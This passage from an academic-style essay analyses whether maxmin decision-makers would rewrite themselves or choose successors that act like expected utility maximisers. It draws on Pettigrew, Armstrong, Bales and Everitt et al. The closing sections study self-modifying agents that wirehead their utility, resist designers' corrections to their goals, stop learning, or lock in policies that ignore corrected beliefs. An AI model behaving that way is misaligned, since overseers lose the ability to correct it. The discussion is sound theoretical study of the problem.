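| Bet if green pays nothing | Bet if green pays 1 | Expected utility | Guaranteed value |
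|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Blue | Red | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Red | Red | 2/3 − b/2 | 5/12 |
| Blue | Blue | 1/3 + b/2 | 5/12 |

The two policies guarantee the same amount, although the first makes both of Ellsberg's choices and the second makes neither. In the second policy, a high b helps when green pays nothing and hurts equally when green pays 1, so the expected payoff doesn't depend on b. The agent therefore no longer strictly prefers Ellsberg's choices, though it would if it knew which bets were coming.

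The only least favourable prior here is b = 1/3, under which all four policies are worth 1/2. A Bayesian successor with this prior might choose either of the last two policies, so it again needs a rule for breaking ties. An unmodified successor would choose the third policy. But if the unmodified successor can toss a coin, it will use one to choose between red and blue in both cases. This also guarantees 1/2, so the agent then has no reason to rewrite itself.

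The first two policies tie only because the odds are even. If green pays nothing with probability 1/3, the first policy guarantees a 5/9 chance of winning and the second only 1/2. But the successor can still tie with the first policy by randomising. If it bets on blue when green pays nothing and tosses a fair coin to choose its bet when green pays 1, it wins with probability 5/9 whatever b is.

If the agent is completely ignorant of these odds, planning in advance can let its successor choose the worse of two bets. Suppose the probability that green pays nothing may be anything from 0 to 1. The worst case is then that green certainly pays nothing, and betting on red when green pays nothing guarantees 1/3. The agent therefore does not care whether its successor bets on red or blue when green pays 1, although the bets are worth 1/2 and 2/3 respectively. If the probability must stay at least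 some fixed margin away from 0 and 1, the agent again strictly prefers blue.

A maxmin agent can also want to be replaced by a bolder successor. Suppose a fair coin determines whether someone will offer the successor a bet on blue or a bet on green, with a sure 1/5 as the alternative to either. An unmodified successor declines both bets, since each may win with a probability of only 1/6, and ends up with 1/5. Tossing its own coin would not help, because each offer includes only one of the two bets. A successor that accepts whichever bet it is offered wins with probability

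1/2 · b + 1/2 · (2/3 − b) = 1/3.

The agent would give up as much as 2/15 to have this successor. The message about which bet is on offer contains no information about the ball, but after receiving it, the agent can no longer hedge between blue and green.

Greinecker and Kuzmics found the same effect in finance. In their simplest example, an asset will be worth either −1 or 1, and a trader who cares only about expected gains can buy or sell up to one unit. The trader thinks the probability of the higher value could be anywhere from, say, 1/4 to 3/4. A maxmin trader who sees the price before choosing buys if it is below −1/2, sells if it is above 1/2, and otherwise does nothing. Economists have used this reluctance to trade to explain why many people stay out of the stock market.

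Now suppose the trader leaves an order in advance that specifies how much to buy or sell at each price, and that every price between −1 and 1 is equally likely whatever the asset's value. An order that copies the cautious behaviour does nothing at prices between −1/2 and 1/2. The trader could instead buy at prices from −1/2 to 0 and sell at prices from 0 to 1/2. The extra purchases and sales are equally likely, so the asset's final value cancels out, and the average gain is

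1/4 · (value + 1/4) + 1/4 · (1/4 − value) = 1/8.

The maxmin trader therefore prefers the bolder order, the one an expected utility maximiser with a probability of 1/2 would place. Greinecker and Kuzmics prove a general version that also covers prices carrying information about the asset. Any order that no expected utility maximiser with the same attitude to risk would place does worse in every state than some other single order. For rules based on a set of priors, the belief that justifies the chosen order lies in the closed convex hull of the set, so it need not be an extreme one. In their setting the trader does not need to toss a coin, because the variation in prices serves the same purpose.

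### Pettigrew's test

An agent that chooses a decision rule for all its future problems is also choosing a policy. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) asks whether a rule would recommend itself if the agent used it to make this choice. He calls a rule self-recommending if it is among the options it permits, and self-undermining if it is not.

Pettigrew's main set-up has two states and two options. Each option has a utility between 0 and 1 in each state, so four numbers describe a problem. The agent does not know which problem it will face and treats all combinations of the four numbers as equally likely, independently of the state. Its probability for the first state may be anything from p to q. For each prior in this range, he evaluates a rule by averaging, across all problems, the utility of the option it would choose. The rule's maxmin value is the lowest of these averages.

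An expected utility maximiser passes the test whatever distribution it has over the problems. Its rule picks the option with the highest expected utility in each problem, so no other rule has a higher average by the agent's own prior. Maxmin fails for the ranges Pettigrew reports. He compared it with a rule that maximises expected utility using the midpoint of the range, (p + q)/2. For ranges that start at 0, and for the range from 0.1 to 0.3, the midpoint rule's lowest average was higher than maxmin's. The midpoint rule also did better by maxmin's standard in one case with three states and one with three options.

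For the range from 0 to 1, one can check this by hand. The two states are interchangeable, so each rule has the same average payoff in both, and therefore under every prior. This equals the average of the chosen option's two payoffs, taken over all problems. The midpoint rule chooses the option with the higher average payoff across the two states, so no rule can beat it, and it averages 37/60, or about 0.617. Maxmin chooses the option whose lower payoff is higher and averages 0.6. Choosing at random gives an average of 0.5.

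The minimax theorem extends the finding to every range wider than a single number. With payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, exact ties almost never occur, so the best policy must match an expected utility maximiser with a least favourable prior in almost every problem. Maxmin does not, since it sometimes takes a sure payoff over a slightly better uncertain one, so a maxmin agent would choose to replace its own rule. The least favourable prior is the one nearest 1/2, where knowing the probability helps least, so the midpoint of the range is not in general the best replacement. For the range from 0.1 to 0.3, using the midpoint of 0.2 improves on maxmin and guarantees about 0.6249, but using 0.3 guarantees about 0.6265.

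These results depend on the agent having a single distribution over the problems and treating them as independent of the state. If the agent knew its problem in advance, maxmin would be optimal by its own standard, because no option has a higher guaranteed value than the one it picks. If the agent instead allowed for every possible distribution, including certainty that both options yield 0, every rule would guarantee 0. All rules, including maxmin, would then be permissible.

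Pettigrew finds something similar for the older maximin rule, which uses no probabilities and compares options by their worst outcomes. Maximin recommends itself because an agent using any rule might face a problem in which every option yields 0. He adds that a permissive rule can recommend itself too easily, so he strengthens maximin to reject an option if another is at least as good in every state and better in some. He shows that the stronger version still recommends itself.

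Pettigrew thinks his test is a stronger objection to maxmin than the usual arguments about sure losses. Those arguments describe one unlucky series of choices, and a tool that performs badly in one situation may make up for it in others. His test uses the rule itself to weigh all the situations. He also argues that a correct theory of rational choice could not forbid its own use. Finally, he argues that his test does not assume that a person's choices at different times must be consistent, since it involves only one decision problem.

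The last of these claims is weaker than it looks. The agent picks a rule, learns which problem it faces, and then applies the rule. Learning the problem acts as a message, and maxmin undermines itself because this message breaks up a hedge, as with the offers of blue and green. A defender who accepts that a maxmin agent's preferences change after such a message can accept that it would choose a different rule beforehand. Pettigrew's test does add evidence about how common the conflict is, since it arises across ordinary problems drawn at random and not just in problems designed to produce it, although the loss in his set-up is small.

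### Arguments that stable agents maximise expected utility

Some writers on AI have argued more generally that an agent able to modify itself will end up maximising expected utility. In *Closest stable alternative preferences*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues that agents that don't maximise expected utility are under pressure to change.

- An agent whose preferences satisfy completeness, continuity, transitivity and independence behaves like an expected utility maximiser.
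- Completeness is trivial and continuity can be granted.
- An agent that violates transitivity or independence can lose resources for no gain through a series of choices.
- The more often the agent expects to face such choices, the more reason it has to behave like an expected utility maximiser.

Armstrong also assumes that others care about the agent's decisions and not its inner workings. He sets aside social pressure, limited computing power and doubts about whether the agent can trust its successor.

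A maxmin agent satisfies every axiom on the list except independence. It can suffer the kind of loss that Armstrong describes, such as paying two fees to end up with its original bet. Armstrong gives two ways to avoid the loss without adopting a single prior. The agent can keep a record of its past decisions and depart from its preferences whenever they would lead to a loss. Or it can make what he calls an ultra choice, choosing once among all possible maps from inputs to outputs. That one choice settles all its future behavior, so the agent need not satisfy independence to avoid losses between choices.

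The ultra choice is the natural reply for a maxmin agent. The agent would never select the policy of paying both fees, since keeping the original bet is better in every state. If the agent can randomise, the minimax theorem implies that its behaviour will still match that of some expected utility maximiser, so Armstrong's conclusion about behaviour holds. But the prior that explains this behaviour depends on which problems the agent expects, whereas an ordinary Bayesian uses the same prior for every problem. An observer who inferred a prior from the maxmin agent's choice of policy could not use it to predict which policy the agent would choose if it expected different problems.

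One of this reply's two weaknesses is computational. An agent that will hear ten yes-or-no messages before a single yes-or-no choice has 2¹⁰²⁴ deterministic policies. Armstrong notes that real agents could not compare everything they might do or consult a full record of what they have done. A Bayesian successor can work out each choice as it comes up, but the agent must first find a least favourable prior, which may be as hard as finding the policy.

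The other weakness is that the result depends on when the agent makes its ultra choice, and nothing in the maxmin rule favors making it at time 0 rather than later. A maxmin agent that can rewrite itself at time 0 will build a successor that bets on blue after hearing "not green". If it can rewrite itself only after hearing "not green", it will prefer a successor that bets on red or tosses a coin.

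To avoid both maximising expected utility and the pressure to do so, an agent would have to care about something stranger than its worst case. Armstrong's *Agents that don't become maximisers* describes an agent that wants its expected utility to fall between 4 and 6. Three actions produce utilities of 0, 5 and 10. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it chooses 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, its expected utility is 5, as it wants. No deterministic policy with transitive choices brings its expected utility into the desired range, so this agent has no reason to become a maximiser.

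Armstrong's example does not extend to maxmin. His agent can reject a policy for being too good, but raising a policy's expected utility under every prior always raises its maxmin value. His remark about information does apply to maxmin, because an agent that can modify itself before information arrives can commit to a plan, so the information can't hurt it.

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* uses a theorem about choosing successors instead of the threat of losses. A leader must choose a successor, who will then face one of several scenarios, each with a known probability of arising. A scenario is an ordered list of actions, each of which leads to a lottery with known probabilities over finitely many outcomes. The theorem has two premises.

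- The leader's behaviour depends only on the list of lotteries in front of it. The post calls this consequentialism, which is a stronger condition than the one that goes by that name here.
- Whenever a possible successor would produce the same lottery as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice of successor produces the same overall lottery as choosing that one.

The post proves that a leader satisfies both premises for any number of scenarios if and only if it maximises expected utility, with further utility functions to break ties.

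The central step is to show that the leader cannot reject a change in one scenario and the opposite change in another. Let d be a change that moves probability from some outcomes to others. Suppose the leader picks lottery L₁ when L₁ + d is available, and L₂ when L₂ − d is available. One can then construct two choices of successor.

| Choice of successor | First candidate | Second candidate | Candidate who acts like the leader |
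|---|---|---|---|
| Two scenarios, in which the leader would pick L₁ and L₂ | Picks L₁ and L₂ | Picks L₁ and L₂ − d | First |
| The same first scenario, and one in which every action gives L₂ − d | Picks L₁ + d, then gets L₂ − d | Picks L₁, then gets L₂ − d | Second |

If the scenarios are equally likely, the first candidate produces the lottery (L₁ + L₂)/2 in both rows, and the second produces (L₁ + L₂ − d)/2. The leader faces the same two lotteries in each row, so the first premise requires it to make the same choice in both, but the second premise requires it to choose differently. To avoid this contradiction, all the changes the leader rejects must point away from a single direction in the space of lotteries, and that direction defines its utility function.

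The theorem as stated does not rule out maxmin, because a maxmin agent maximises expected utility when all the probabilities are known. A bet on blue does not correspond to any one lottery, and treating it as one would assume that the agent has a single prior, which is the point in dispute.

One can extend the test to scenarios that contain acts such as bets on blue. A maxmin agent that applies its rule afresh in each scenario then fails the test. In the example with the offers of blue and green, a successor that acts like the agent would take the sure 1/5 in both cases, but the agent prefers a successor that accepts the bets. An agent that chooses whole policies by maxmin satisfies the second premise, because it wants its successor to follow the policy it has chosen. But it violates the first, because it takes a sure 1/5 over a bet on blue if that is the only choice it will ever face, and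 takes the bet if the offer was equally likely to be a bet on green.

The argument against a maxmin agent that plans ahead therefore depends mostly on the first premise. Under that premise, the agent cannot take account of scenarios that did not arise, but it must do so to keep its hedge. The post includes the premise in its definition of a consequentialist and gives no separate argument that a stable agent must satisfy it. It also acknowledges that people seldom choose their own successors, but suggests that choosing what to think next might have a similar structure.

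*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines a related argument that advanced AI would behave as if it maximised expected utility. The argument assumes that violating any of the four axioms exposes an agent to a sure loss, and that a sufficiently capable system would avoid sure losses. Bales finds that the first assumption fails for continuity. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, but this is not a sure loss, because the bad outcome might have happened without the payment.

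A maxmin agent satisfies continuity, so this gap does not help it. More importantly here, Bales assumes that the agent has credences, that is, definite probabilities for the outcomes of its actions, and he acknowledges that someone could challenge this. A maxmin agent does not meet this assumption, so the argument would need a further step to apply to it.

### Judging the future by present goals

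All these arguments assume that an agent judges possible successors by its current standards. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, show how much depends on this assumption. In their model, each action affects the world and also selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. They compare three kinds of agent, each with a single probabilistic belief about what it will observe.

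- A hedonistic agent evaluates each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. Its best move is to adopt a utility function that gives every history the maximum value of 1.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its present policy will continue to choose its actions. It is indifferent to self-modification and may damage itself by accident.
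- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its modified self will act. If it starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function, along the history that actually occurs.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever. A hedonistic program would use the bug, but a realistic one would not, because its later self would then stop trying to win and so would win fewer games.

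A maxmin agent must judge the future by its present set of priors as well as its present utility function, because it can change both. If it evaluated a successor by the successor's own beliefs, it could build one that is certain the ball is blue, bet on blue and count the bet as worth 1. The model of Everitt and colleagues does not need the requirement about priors, because modification never changes their agents' belief.

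The result about ignorant agents extends easily to naive maxmin agents. Such an agent expects to keep to its plan, so it sees no benefit in rewriting itself.

The result about realistic agents carries over to maxmin agents only in part. At each step of its proof, a new policy that would do worse than the original after some observation, and no better after any other, has lower expected utility now, because every observation has positive probability. The agent therefore never selects it. For a maxmin agent, this reasoning requires dynamic consistency. The reasoning holds if the set of priors is rectangular and gives every observation a positive probability, and such an agent has no reason to change how it acts.

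With the original set of priors, the step fails because of the reversal in the urn. No policy is best both at the start and after every message, so the agent cannot begin with a policy that is optimal in the sense the proof requires. A realistic maxmin agent that can fix its policy at time 0 can still do as well as possible by its initial standard. It does so by changing how it would otherwise act, whereas Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents gain nothing from such a change.

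Judging the future by present utility also does not guarantee that a maxmin agent will preserve its goals. In the earlier example, reversing the agent's utility function as the message arrives makes it bet on blue. If neither version can toss a coin, the agent values the successor with reversed goals at 2/3 and its unmodified self at 1/2, and would therefore prefer to be replaced. An expected utility maximiser that updates by Bayes' rule would never strictly prefer such a replacement, because its unmodified self already does the best it can. The maxmin agent does not need such a successor if it can leave an instruction to bet on blue, and in most other problems reversed goals would serve it badly.

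Everitt and colleagues warn that realistic agents also have drawbacks. If the designers gave the agent the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its utility function over time may rewrite itself to stop learning.

A maxmin agent that fixes its policy may resist corrections to its beliefs. Suppose it leaves its successor an instruction to bet on blue after "not green", and someone then opens the urn and counts 20 blue balls. Given "not green", the probability of red is now 3/5, but the successor still bets on blue. If the agent had foreseen that someone might count the balls, it would have built a successor that uses the count.
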